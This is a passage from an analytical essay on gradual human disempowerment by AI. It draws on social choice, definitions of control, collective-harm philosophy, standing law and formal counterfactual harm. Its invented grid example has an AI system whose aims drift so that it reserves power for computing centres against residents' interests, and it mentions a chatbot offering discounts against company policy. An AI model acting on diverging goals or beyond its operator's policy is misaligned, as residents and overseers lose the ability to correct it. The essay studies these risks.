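In the model's terminal state, there is only one minimal coalition, and it is decisive for all choices. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a social choice study of how to combine individual judgements into a collective one, treats a rule with this structure as oligarchic, meaning that the only winning coalitions are one group and every larger group that contains it. If that group has a single member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls that member a dictator.

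We can't tell from the number of minimal coalitions alone whether humans have lost control. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury, and it is entirely human. A board of five AI systems that votes by majority has ten, so it is far from the terminal state even though no human has any say. To identify the worrying case, in which a single coalition with no humans in it decides everything, we also need the composition metric. Boudreaux describes the end state in those terms in the interview, with AI systems in charge.

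The structure alone also doesn't make the state irreversible, since an oligarchy can in principle hand power back. Moon and Boudreaux base their worry about irreversibility on further claims about lost skills and institutions. The model's more modest contribution is to let someone record that control is moving before anyone is worse off, if they can find out who really decides.

### Delegation and loss of control

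People often hand over decisions without losing control of what they care about. A delivery company lets its drivers decide how to handle traffic, and it stays in control as long as the parcels arrive. So handing a decision to an AI system isn't always a loss for humans, although every seat that goes to one counts as a loss in the board example.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* to explain what control is. They complain that much of the literature on losing control never defines it. On their definition, someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some action, so nobody controls the sunrise. "Someone" can be a person, a company, a country or even a loosely organised profession.

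Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working control loop, meaning they can sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, as a heater must be powerful enough for the coldest day. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, a requirement that is not met when a delivery driver who is paid by the mile takes the longest route.

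The town council could still meet all four requirements after it hands claims to an AI system. The council would set the rules for who gets help, check a sample of decisions, and be able to change the rules or replace the system. It loses control when it can no longer tell whether the decisions follow its rules, or when it finds that they don't and has no one who can correct them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real-world use of language models, makes a similar distinction for individuals. It does not treat deferring to an AI as in itself a problem or a sign of disempowerment.

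The critic of gradual disempowerment goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned and more competent AI could be a grave mistake. Chin and colleagues' definition allows such a handover as long as people can still change the goals, but not one that nobody can revise, however wise the AI is.

Chin and colleagues also show that people can lose control without AI gaining any. Courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine will struggle to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system is giving verdicts. This is a problem for the second premise, because nobody new is directing the outcomes. A better version would be that people lose control when they can no longer set, change or achieve the goals that matter to them, whether or not an AI system directs the outcome instead.

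Chin and colleagues stress that loss of control in their sense has long been possible and can happen with AI far below superintelligence. One of their examples is an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. If that counts, the better version makes loss of control common and usually trivial. They deal with this problem by insisting that any claim about control specify who has it and at what level. Air Canada lost control of some discounts but not of the airline. The argument about harm schemes needs a loss of control at a level high enough that people can't fix the failure by changing something above it.

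### An electricity grid

An invented example helps track when control, income and the ability to recover change. Suppose a region hands its electricity grid to an AI system. The elected council tells the system to keep power cheap and reliable, and the system does this better than the engineers did. Cheap power attracts business, and average income rises to 110, compared with 100 without the handover. For simplicity, assume both numbers stay constant until something changes them.

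The engineers retire one by one, and the council sees no reason to replace them. By year 8, the region no longer has enough skilled staff to run the grid itself or train successors, but no one loses power. In year 12, the system's aims diverge from the residents' interests. It might, for example, start reserving power for computing centres that are no use to them. Average income falls to 85.

| Years | What happens | Average income | Income without the handover |
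|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | AI runs the grid, and staff could take it back | 110 | 100 |
| 8–11 | Too few staff remain to run the grid or train others | 110 | 100 |
| 12 onwards | The system's aims depart from residents' interests | 85 | 100 |

Years 0 to 11 resemble relative disempowerment, since residents are richer but have less influence over what happens to their electricity. Even after year 12 this is not absolute disempowerment, because an income of 85 is a serious loss but most people can still easily afford food.

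The AI system starts running the region's grid in year 0, but for the first eight years the council has only delegated control. The council sets the goals, the system meets them, and engineers can take over if the system stops. The region loses control in year 8, when the council can no longer intervene, although the council won't discover this until it wants something the system doesn't provide. In year 12 the goals no longer fit, and the council can't correct them.

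Year 8 is the best answer on Chin and colleagues' account, because a control loop that cannot intervene no longer provides control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational catastrophe, suggests a later date. It defines permanent disempowerment as losing practical influence over important decisions and permanently having no realistic way to restore it, and notes that dependence doesn't necessarily lead there. From year 8 the region may have no way back, but the system still responds to what the council wants, so on this definition the disempowerment is complete only in year 12.

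The staffing threshold is an assumption, though it has a parallel in economics. MIT describes a model in which very accurate AI discourages people from learning things for themselves, which also depletes the general knowledge everyone relies on. That knowledge must stay above a critical level to sustain itself, so the model has a tipping point. But this is only a model, and a real region might notice the retirements, pay a few engineers to stay, or hire some from a neighbour that kept its own.

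### Whose control was it?

So far, the region's council has stood in for everybody, but many residents never had much control over the grid. Perhaps a minister and three managers set the prices, and the villages at the end of the line always had the worst service, no matter who complained. To the villagers, the handover may look like a change of rulers. Some people conclude that there is nothing to lose. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) as an example of the argument that humans never had control.

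Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They state that they are not arguing that existing institutions are just or give people everything they want. Their argument requires only that people have some influence now and would have less later.

This is a fair answer for anyone whose influence came from being needed. The engineers could strike, so the managers had to keep them reasonably content. Villagers never had a vote on prices, but some had a little influence through relatives who worked as engineers in the control room. None of this influence appears in the company's articles, and it disappears when the AI system takes over, even if the same minister and managers keep their titles.

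The answer is weaker for people whom nobody needed before the handover. A resident who is too ill to work and can't vote had little leverage under the managers, and an AI system that treats every village alike may serve her better than they did. She may have much to fear from year 12, but the handover itself takes little influence from her. The statement that "humanity lost control of the grid" in year 8 leaves out that the chief engineer lost more influence than she did.

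Moon and Boudreaux's composition metric can hide it too. If an AI system replaces a human dictator, the number of humans in the minimal coalition falls from one to zero, but the number of decisions everyone else in the country can influence stays at zero. The metric would show a complete loss of human control even though almost nobody's position changed. The size of the minimal coalition is more informative here because it would have shown, long before the replacement, that one person decided everything.

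If the critic is right, the most plausible bad outcome may be that control passes to a small number of people who own or command the AI systems, rather than to the systems themselves. "Loss of human control" would be the wrong name for this, since those people would still be human. But they would not need the rest of the population to work, pay taxes or serve in the army, whereas previous rulers always needed at least some of that. A dictator with an AI workforce and an AI police force has less reason to make concessions than one whose officers might desert. This raises a question about domination, which is whether living at the mercy of such a person is already a harm, even if that person is kind.

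Given this objection, the second premise should claim that people could lose the unequal influence they have today, because humanity as a whole does not have control now. Much of that influence depends on others needing them, and AI could take it away whether the new rulers are machines, shareholders or the same minister as before. In the grid region, the engineers would lose the most, then the council and the voters who elect it, and the woman who was too ill to work would lose the least.

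## Who is the injured party when a harm is spread over everyone?

In the grid example, each engineer who retired could say what influence they had lost, but most residents couldn't, because each had so little to begin with. The third premise is that the harms of losing control are diffuse, collective or counterfactual. Air pollution is also diffuse and collective, and lawyers and philosophers have spent decades asking who counts as injured when smoke drifts over a whole country.

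### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Smuha applies some of this work to AI. Smuha uses Feinberg's idea of harm as a setback to an interest, counts only wrongful setbacks, and asks whose interest is set back.

If the police use a face-recognition program that works badly on dark skin, a black man they stop because of a false match suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the individual harms to all the people of colour whom the program misidentifies, even if they have never met. Societal harm goes beyond that sum and is a setback to an interest of society as a whole. Everyone, including white people and people who never walk past the camera, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

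In the third premise, "collective" instead describes a harm to a group as a group, such as the townspeople's loss of their say over welfare policy. Smuha would presumably call that a societal harm.

Her closest example to the welfare office is the use of AI in public administration, including to allocate benefits. The officials who make the final decision may not know enough to judge whether the system's suggestion is lawful, and in an office with a large backlog, a careful review looks like a delay. A claimant who gets a wrong decision may be able to challenge it. But if officials can't answer for the legality of what they sign, that also weakens the rule of law, which matters even to people who never claim benefits.

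This suggests that society is the injured party when decisions are handed over to AI, but Smuha's category doesn't yet cover every such case. She worries about decisions that may be unlawful and that people can't properly contest, whereas the welfare office loses control even if every decision is lawful and correct. To extend her category to the welfare office, we have to claim that society has an interest in being able to take back control of decisions, separate from its interest in good decisions.

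She counts only wrongful setbacks, so someone must also have done wrong. If the council bought the system openly and the voters supported it, a critic could say that the town gave up its control legitimately. The best reply may be that today's voters had no right to give away a power that belonged equally to the voters of 2050, but that is a difficult judgment for an annotator filling in an incident form.

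### Why few people would complain

EU law relies mainly on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often won't. Her examples are discrimination, voter manipulation and AI in public decisions. All three reasons also apply to a gradual handover of control, which she doesn't discuss.

In what she calls the knowledge gap problem, people don't know that an AI system has harmed them, or can't prove it, because they can't see how it works or how an organisation uses it. The gap is wider in the welfare office because there may be nothing wrong with the system. The residents would need to know that the caseworkers had stopped reading the files, and the caseworkers have good reason not to tell them.

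The threshold problem is that the harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of a complaint. In a town with 20,000 voters, each voter had one twenty-thousandth of a say over welfare policy, and no lawyer would take a case over losing that.

In the egocentrism problem, people accept a practice because they benefit from it, such as by getting a service in return for their data, even though it harms others as well. A claimant who gets her money in two days instead of two weeks has little reason to object to how the office reached its decision. People who trade their data for a free app may regret it once they see the adverts. Handing over control to a competent system may give them nothing to regret for years, so the problem gets worse as the system improves.

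Even if someone complains, societal harm is hard to trace. Smuha writes that it usually appears late and is less tangible than an oil spill. It seldom comes from a single use of AI, since a practice that is tolerable once can become harmful when repeated. It also involves the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can say who is responsible.

She finds many hands at three levels, and all three are present in the handover. Within the AI system, one company may supply the model, another the software that sorts the claims, and a third the records. Within the office, a manager set the targets, the council cut the training budget, and each caseworker signed a little faster than the year before.

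The highest level is the network of organisations that use such systems. If one town loses its last skilled caseworker, it can hire one from the next town, so the first town to hand its claims over to such a system does little damage. Once every town has done so, there is nobody left to hire, even though the last town did the same thing as the first.

### The harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a simpler case of the same difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Nefsky's version, from *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a victim is wired to a machine whose dial has a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns it up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but by the end he is in agony. Each torturer can say that the pain would have been just as bad without him. Every caseworker can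 say the same about the loss of human control if no single act of delegation noticeably changes who runs the welfare office.

Parfit argued that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky objects that this doesn't explain which acts belong to the set. A torturer whose turn made no difference can argue that the turn was therefore not among the acts that did the harm. Parfit later withdrew his argument, concluding in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

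Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to show that the puzzle cannot arise. He is defending consequentialism, which judges acts by their results and so has trouble condemning an act that has none. He thinks many of these cases contain a hidden trigger. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes 25 more birds to suffer. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing that suffering. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird after every sale.

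The torture machine has no obvious trigger, because each turn raises the current only slightly. Kagan argues that at least one turn must still make a difference the victim can feel, because denying this leads to a contradiction. Suppose we ask the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. At zero he says no. If no two neighbouring settings felt different, his answer would never change, and he would still say no at a thousand, when he is in agony. The difference he feels may be small, enough only to turn a firm "no" into a hesitant one. Each torturer risks making the turn that causes it.

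One objection is that the victim's answer could change without any change in how he feels. Kagan replies that the victim is directly reporting what he feels, so a different report is good evidence of a different feeling. Nefsky was not persuaded and still holds, in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post, sides with Kagan, arguing that people always misdescribe such cases and that either many contributions each make a tiny difference or a few make a large one.

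Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences because the expected effect of one purchase need not equal the average effect. If shops and suppliers routinely throw meat away, a lost sale can simply add to the waste, and the chance that it changes an order may be far below 1 in 25.

Others try to condemn the torturers without showing that any one of them made a difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose account Nefsky discusses, holds people accountable for what a group does if they intend to do their part in its project. This account fits the torturers better than the caseworkers, who share no project of giving up control and are each trying to get through their cases. Kutz classes such cases, including much environmental damage, as unstructured collective harms.

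Nefsky herself thinks we do have to show that the single act matters to the outcome, but she argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making the difference between one outcome and another. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) also discusses a useful distinction between the outcome people care about and the underlying quantity to which each act adds, such as greenhouse gases in climate change. A delegated claim adds to the number of claims that no human has decided, even if it doesn't affect the town's ability to govern itself.

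### Which delegation does the damage?

The handover of decisions probably has triggers. Suppose the welfare office gets 1,000 difficult claims a year, and its caseworkers keep their skills as long as they decide at least 200 of them without the AI system. They can pass 800 claims to the system without losing anything, but if they pass on one more, the office loses its ability to decide such claims. Suppose also that rebuilding this ability would take 5,000 hours of training, and that passing on a claim saves one hour.

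If a caseworker thinks her colleagues are equally likely to pass on any number of the other 999 claims, from 0 to 999, then a claim she passes on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the 801st. Passing it on saves her one hour, but the expected loss is five hours, so on Kagan's reasoning she should decide the claim herself.

This argument works only because the caseworker doesn't know how many claims her colleagues will pass on. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day does no harm by buying one too, since 67 is not a multiple of 25. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that her colleagues will pass on 300 claims can be sure that passing on one more is harmless. If she knows that they will pass on 900, she can be sure that the skills will be lost whatever she does.

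Even if Kagan is right, his answer concerns the people who contribute to a harm, and harm schemes also require identifying who suffered it. In the torture case, the victim is clear but it is hard to find someone who injured him, so the case would have trouble only with CSET's requirement of a direct link. The handover has neither an obvious injurer nor an obvious victim. The man who made the 801st claim may have received the right amount on the right day, and he never had the ability that the office lost by passing his claim on.

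### Standing in American courts

US federal courts have their own version of the victim requirement, called standing. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992). The plaintiff must have suffered an injury, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it. The injury must be concrete, actual or imminent, and particularised, meaning that it affects the plaintiff personally.

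The conservation groups that sued in Lujan objected that government agencies no longer had to consult wildlife officials about whether projects they funded abroad threatened endangered species. Two members had visited the habitats of the Nile crocodile in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka, and meant to return but had no definite plans. The Court held that an intention to return "some day" did not make the injury imminent. It also held that Congress could not give every citizen a right to sue merely because an agency had skipped a required procedure. An interest in the government obeying the law does not give any individual standing, because everyone shares it.

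In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They couldn't show that anyone had listened to their own calls, because the surveillance was secret. This is an extreme case of Smuha's knowledge gap.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending" to give standing, and that the plaintiffs' feared injury depended on a series of guesses about what the government would do. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad for conversations they no longer dared to have by phone, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that a "substantial risk" of harm had sometimes been enough.

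A resident who sued over the welfare office's reliance on the AI system would probably fail. If the system wrongly refused her benefits, she would have an injury, but a court could correct that decision without changing how the office works. If she complained that in ten years nobody would be able to run the office without the system, her injury would be neither personal nor imminent.

People can sue over a harm that many others share. In Federal Election Commission v. Akins (1998), the Court let a group of voters sue for information about a lobbying organisation's political spending, even though every other voter lacked the same information, because the lack was concrete. American courts also treat lost influence as an injury if the loss is unequal. In Baker v. Carr (1962), voters in overpopulated districts could sue because their votes counted for less than other people's. In the welfare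 town, every vote loses the same amount of influence over welfare policy, so no resident can show that their vote counts for less than a neighbour's.

### The climate cases in Europe

European courts have been more willing to hear cases about harms that everyone shares. The Dutch foundation Urgenda sued its government for doing too little about climate change. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Dutch law allows a foundation to sue on behalf of people with similar interests, so Urgenda did not have to identify a particular injured person. The court accepted that Dutch residents' interests were similar enough to combine.

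The Dutch government also made the torturers' argument, pointing out that the Netherlands produces only a small share of the world's emissions. The court answered that every country is responsible for its share and that no reduction is negligible.

Kagan rejects dividing up responsibility this way in general. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Crediting each with five lives could justify the fifth in staying to help when she could have saved someone else. But the Dutch court could rely on more than shares, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to global warming, while one more delegated claim may add nothing to the loss of control.

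The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower approach in April 2024, in KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland. Four older women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that weak Swiss climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court refused to consider the four women's individual complaints. To count as a victim of climate change, an individual must show that it affects her with high intensity and that she has a pressing need for protection, a threshold the court called especially high.

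The court did accept the association's complaint and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. The association had to be lawfully established, have the purpose of defending people against such threats, and be genuinely able to represent them. It did not have to show that any of its members would have qualified as a victim, so an association can win a case that none of its members could have brought alone.

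Smuha, writing before this ruling, thought that cases like Urgenda could give only limited help against societal harm, because courts typically still require proof of harm to individuals. The Swiss case partly supports this view. The judges tied the association's standing to the special features of climate change and ruled out a general right for anyone to sue in the public interest. They also had solid evidence that heat kills older people. A residents' association that complained about the welfare office would lack comparable evidence of harm, because its members would be healthy and would have received their money on time.

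### Environmental rights without a victim

Legislators can also write rules that don't require a victim. Smuha takes three examples from EU environmental law, which treats a clean environment as an interest of society and tries to prevent damage.

The EU requires an environmental impact assessment before an authority approves a project that is likely to have significant effects on the environment, and the public can comment. Smuha proposes a similar process for AI. A public body would assess a system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying it, publish the assessment, and invite comments. It would then evaluate the system regularly and open it to independent audits.

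Her second example is monitoring. The European Environment Agency collects independent information about the state of the environment, and Smuha suggests that a new or existing agency could do the same for AI's effects on society, including long-term ones.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 international agreement, gives people rights to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions, and go to court. Smuha describes these as rights that anyone can use without proving individual harm. This is true of the right to information, which people can use without even giving a reason. But the Convention lets countries restrict some court challenges to people with a sufficient interest or an impaired right, though environmental organisations that meet national requirements automatically qualify. In US federal courts, Lujan would also be an obstacle to a universal right to sue.

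If these rights covered AI, a resident of the welfare town could ask what would happen to claims if the system failed, and could challenge the council for buying it without an assessment. She could do both without having lost any money. But an assessment made before the purchase would describe an office where caseworkers still check every suggestion, and no new assessment would be prompted if they stopped. Monitoring, or a journalist who can request the office's records, is more likely to catch that change.

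The EU has adopted some of this for AI. Smuha welcomed the public enforcement in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but objected that the proposal gave citizens no right to complain to a regulator and no say in risk assessments. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. Before using many high-risk systems, public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Although this assessment comes before any harm, it must still identify the categories of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them.

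### Measuring influence

An inspector can measure the mercury in a river sample and compare the result with a limit based on what mercury does to people. There is no agreed unit, however, for how much say a town has over its welfare policy. The results of Moon and Boudreaux's metrics, for example, depend on whether the analyst records the caseworker or the AI system as the decision-maker.

Smuha acknowledges that AI's societal harms are harder to measure than typical environmental ones. She suggests breaking abstract interests into more concrete elements, as the World Justice Project does in its index of the rule of law by country. This seems feasible for the welfare office, where an auditor could test how many caseworkers can still decide a difficult claim unaided.

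A limit on delegation is harder to set than a limit on pollution. Less pollution is nearly always better because it is an unwanted by-product, but delegation is the reason for buying the system, and a town that delegated nothing would just have slower payments. A regulator would need to know how much delegation is too much, and the answer may depend on whether the next town still has caseworkers.

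*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by the Swedish government's National Board of Trade, describes a similar gap in EU law, but for lawful AI products that shape what people see, believe and buy. One recommended video about dieting harms nobody, but millions of recommendations that push a whole population towards the same behaviour might cause harm. The Board argues that EU rules can't deal with this well because they depend on finding illegal content, a technical fault or a harmed individual.

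The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks. But according to the National Board of Trade, it sets no enforceable threshold for acting on a slow erosion of people's judgement or of democracy when nobody has broken the law. No authority has a clear mandate to manage long-term effects on society either. The Board compares this gap to early EU chemicals law, which dealt with specific substances and isolated hazards. The EU later adopted broader rules, called REACH, to deal with widespread and repeated exposure to many chemicals at once.

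Influence on a population is sometimes measurable, even if no individual can detect it. The National Board of Trade cites an experiment by Bond and colleagues (2012) on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections. Some users saw a message encouraging them to vote, usually with pictures of friends who had clicked to say they had voted. The researchers compared users who saw different messages or none, and estimated that the messages produced about 340,000 extra votes. Very few of those voters could have said whether they would otherwise have stayed at home.

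This result is about higher turnout, which is hardly an injury. The Board also concedes that researchers still dispute the size of some effects it worries about, including filter bubbles, in which people mostly see information that fits what they already believe. But the same method could help researchers study what happens when people hand decisions over to AI. They could compare towns that had handed over decisions on welfare claims with towns that hadn't, as long as some towns still made those decisions themselves.

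Regulators don't always need to wait for such a study. The Board points out that the Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not anyone has shown that a user was hurt. A similar rule could apply to any AI system that handled more than, say, half of a country's welfare claims. The authorities would only have to count claims, without deciding who the injured party was. But the count wouldn't distinguish a town that had kept its skilled caseworkers from one that had let them all go.

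## Can people be harmed by losing control if they are no worse off?

The third premise also covers harms that people can identify only by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This problem would remain even if the grid region had only one resident, with nobody else to share the harm.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

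In the grid example, a region hands its electricity grid to an AI system in year 0 and becomes unable to take it back in year 8. For simplicity, suppose every resident has the average income. For the first 12 years, a resident has 110 a year instead of the 100 she would have had without the handover, so she gains 10 a year. From year 12 she has 85 instead of 100, so the handover costs her 15 a year. Her gain stays the same in year 8 because neither her income nor the income she would otherwise have had changes.

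If people are harmed only when they are worse off on balance, the harm comes even later. A resident who has lived in the region since year 0 has gained 120 by the end of year 11. She then loses 15 a year and breaks even at the end of year 19, so if she dies in year 15, the handover has benefited her overall.

The date also depends on which action we examine. Suppose the council had handed over the grid but kept enough engineers to run it. If we ignore their wages, income would still have been 110 until year 12, when the engineers would have taken over again and brought it to 100. The decision not to replace the engineers therefore brought no early gains to offset the later loss, so it harms residents as soon as their income falls to 85. The handover, judged alone, does no overall harm for another eight years.

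Now suppose the system's aims never diverge from the residents' interests, and income stays at 110 forever. The council still can't take the grid back, but each resident is 10 better off every year. On the counterfactual account, nobody is ever a victim of this handover.

### Two formal definitions

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. They argue that defining harm has become more urgent because the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. Like Richens and colleagues, they base their definition on causal models, sets of equations describing how some variables determine others.

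Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible y′, and

- a is the action someone took, and ā is the default action with which we compare it
- x is the context, meaning facts that the action can't change
- Y is the outcome variable, y is the outcome that occurred, and y′ is an outcome that might have occurred under the default action
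- M is the causal model
- P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y; M) is the probability that the outcome would have been y′ under the default action, given what did happen
- U is the utility of the person affected, or how good the situation is by her own preferences.

The term max{0, …} counts an alternative only if she would have done better in it. If the default is that the engineers keep running the grid, the handover's harm is 0 while income is 110 and rises to 15 once income falls to 85.

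This definition can distinguish between actions with the same average result. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. The expected harm is therefore zero for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

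The averages in the grid example could hide harm in the same way. Suppose that in the early years four residents in five gain 15 and one in five loses 10. Average income still rises by 10, which is an expected benefit of 12 minus an expected harm of 2. So the region may have victims from year 0. But they would have the same complaint if the council could take the grid back the next morning, so they were harmed by the change in who earns money from electricity, not by the loss of control.

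The formula can also be applied before the outcome is known. Suppose the council estimated in year 0 that income in year 12 had a 60% chance of being 110 and a 40% chance of being 85. Expected income would be 100, the same as without the handover. The expected benefit and the expected harm would each be 6. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting the harm again, multiplied by a number λ that represents how much the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm. Any council with a λ above zero would then refuse the handover. The council could record this expected harm before anyone had lost anything, but the 40% would be a guess.

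Comparing people with how they would have done alone becomes harder as they lose their skills. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers systems that narrow a human expert's options to a short list. By its definition, such a system can do harm only in cases that the expert would have got right alone. This makes sense while the expert is skilled. But as the caseworkers in the welfare office forget how to judge difficult claims, they would get fewer of them right by themselves, so the system's measured harm falls. When nobody can decide such claims unaided, the measured harm on those claims is zero. An analyst could avoid this strange result only by comparing the system with the caseworkers as they were before it arrived.

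Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. They model a situation as M = ((𝒰, 𝒱, ℛ), ℱ, u, d). Here 𝒰 is the set of variables determined outside the model, 𝒱 is the set of variables determined within it, ℛ gives the values each variable can take, and ℱ is the set of equations that link them. One variable in 𝒱 is the outcome, O. The function u gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and d is the default utility, on the same scale.

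Suppose an event X = x happens and the outcome is O = o. The event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: The outcome is worse than the default, so u(o) < d.
- H2: There is an alternative event X = x′ and a better outcome o′, with u(o) < u(o′), such that X being x rather than x′ caused O to be o rather than o′.

The harm is strict if it also meets a third:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that really would have followed from x′.

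In most cases o′ and o″ are the same. In the grid example, x is the handover, x′ is leaving the engineers in charge, o is an income of 85, and both o′ and o″ are an income of 100. Dividing the incomes by 200 would turn them into utilities between 0 and 1. If d corresponds to an income of 100, the handover causes strict harm from year 12. In the version where income stays at 110, the handover never meets H1.

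### Choosing the baseline

The default matters most when it is unclear what someone was entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues use the example of Batman deciding not to give Robin a set of golf clubs. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the simple counterfactual account implies that Batman has harmed him, which sounds absurd. If the default is having no clubs, Robin is not harmed. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, the default is plausibly having clubs, and the same decision harms him. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but perhaps not in Europe.

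A dispute over an AI system can have the same structure. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital AI that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the AI's reading with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the AI was the best policy, so the right comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. The formal definition doesn't settle who is right, which Beckers and colleagues consider a strength because it shows exactly what the two sides disagree about.

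Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never cause harm, because an action is harmful only if it leaves people worse off than the default would. The next table applies this definition to the grid. The last row assumes that the region could have negotiated a share of the operator's profits, which would have raised income to 120.

| Default action | Yearly harm from year 12 if income falls to 85 | Yearly harm if income stays at 110 |
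|---|---|---|
| Engineers keep running the grid | 15 | 0 |
| Hand over the grid, as the region did | 0 | 0 |
| Hand it to a system whose aims never diverge | 25 | 0 |
| Hand it to such a system for a share of the profits | 35 | 10 |

The second row could become the natural choice over time. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. If every region hands its grid to an AI system, the handover becomes standard practice, and a lawyer for the operator could argue that it is the default. Beckers and colleagues object to default actions partly because a default can itself be harmful. A doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient with a rare allergy has harmed her, even though the prescription was the default. In such cases Richens and colleagues would compare the drug with no treatment. That gives the right answer, but only if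 the analyst recognizes that the usual baseline is wrong.

A default utility has its own problems. If d is the utility of an income of 80, perhaps because nobody is entitled to more than a decent minimum, the residents aren't harmed even at 85. If d is instead the utility of an income of 120, residents at 110 are harmed only if they had a better alternative, because H2 also requires one. They had one only if the model includes the profit-sharing contract as an option. In that case a bad bargain harmed them, whether or not the council could still take back the grid.

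### If someone else would have taken over

Suppose that if the region had kept its engineers, the national operator would have forced a similar AI system on it, and income would have fallen to 85 in year 12 anyway. The handover then makes no difference to anyone's income, so on the simple counterfactual account it harms nobody. A company that automates a service could use the same defence whenever a rival was about to automate it.

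Philosophers call this problem pre-emption. In Richens and colleagues' version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob loses his clubs either way, but it seems obvious that Alice harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues solve the problem with a more careful definition of causation. To test whether an event caused an outcome, they allow an analyst to change the event while holding some other variables at their actual values. The national operator did not in fact take over the grid. If we hold that fixed and imagine that the region had not handed over the grid either, the engineers would still be in charge and income would be 100, so the region's decision did cause the loss. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by measuring harm along one causal path, ignoring the decision's effect on the national operator.

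This works less well if the alternative was even worse. Richens and colleagues compare two cases. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2 from him. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case but not in the second, although the two cases have identical causal models. They conclude that there are two kinds of harm, direct and total, and that we have to decide which one we are asking about.

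If the national operator's system would have cut each resident's income to 70, the handover that left it at 85 directly harmed her by 15 but made her 15 better off overall. In Beckers and colleagues' terms, the handover harmed her but did not strictly harm her, because she was better off overall and condition H3 was therefore not met. The council could admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

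The residents could reply that the council had other options. Beckers and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that injures its own driver, Bob, by steering into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The manufacturer programmed the car to choose between the fence and doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely. Bob says the car should have alerted him and that he would have avoided both collisions. If the model includes this third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict harm. Similarly, an operator might say the region could choose only between two AI systems, while the residents say it could have sued the national operator and kept its engineers.

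Pre-emption is therefore a manageable problem if somebody has lost something. It doesn't help us find a victim where income stays at 110.

### People who would not have existed

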